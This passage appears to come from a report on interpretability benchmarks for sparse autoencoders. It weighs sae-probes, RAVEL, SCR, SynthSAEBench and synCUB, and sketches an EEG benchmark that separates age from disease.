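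| synCUB | Image models | 43 bird attributes | Partly: edits aim to change one attribute | Edit the image | Untrained SAE, random activations |

### The missing medical benchmark

As of October 2026, no shared medical benchmark seems to control the correlation between age and disease. Karvonen and colleagues suggest extending sparse probing to biology and vision models, but that would test only whether a feature predicts a label, not whether it separates age from disease.

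The design of SCR would transfer more usefully. An evaluator could train a classifier to detect abnormal EEG recordings, using older patients with abnormal recordings and younger patients with normal ones. The evaluator could then remove the features for age and test the classifier on a balanced set. In the example with 1,000 patients, 100 younger patients have abnormal recordings. The test set could include 50 of them and 50 patients from each of the other three groups, and the remaining 50 could help train the oracle classifier. For dementia, the five younger patients would be too few, so a shared benchmark would probably need to combine patients from several hospitals and balance the scanner or recording equipment as well as age.

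### Choosing a benchmark

The sae-probes benchmark is the safest choice for testing whether a language-model SAE has features for a list of concepts, with a random SAE of the same sparsity for comparison. Testing whether each feature responds only to its concept requires a separate measurement.

RAVEL is best for testing whether an intervention can change one fact without changing a related one. The evaluator should report the cause and isolation scores separately and include the score without any intervention. SCR tests something similar for gender and sentiment, but it is suitable only for detecting large differences between SAEs, and only when few features are removed and the results are averaged over several runs.

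Testing whether correlated training data causes an SAE to merge concepts requires varying the correlation. SynthSAEBench allows this for thousands of features with known ground truth, and the four-concept sentences allow it in a real language model. For image models, synCUB tests how features respond when one attribute is edited. A medical evaluator has to start from the EEG procedure and add age-matched groups, because no public benchmark can replace that step.
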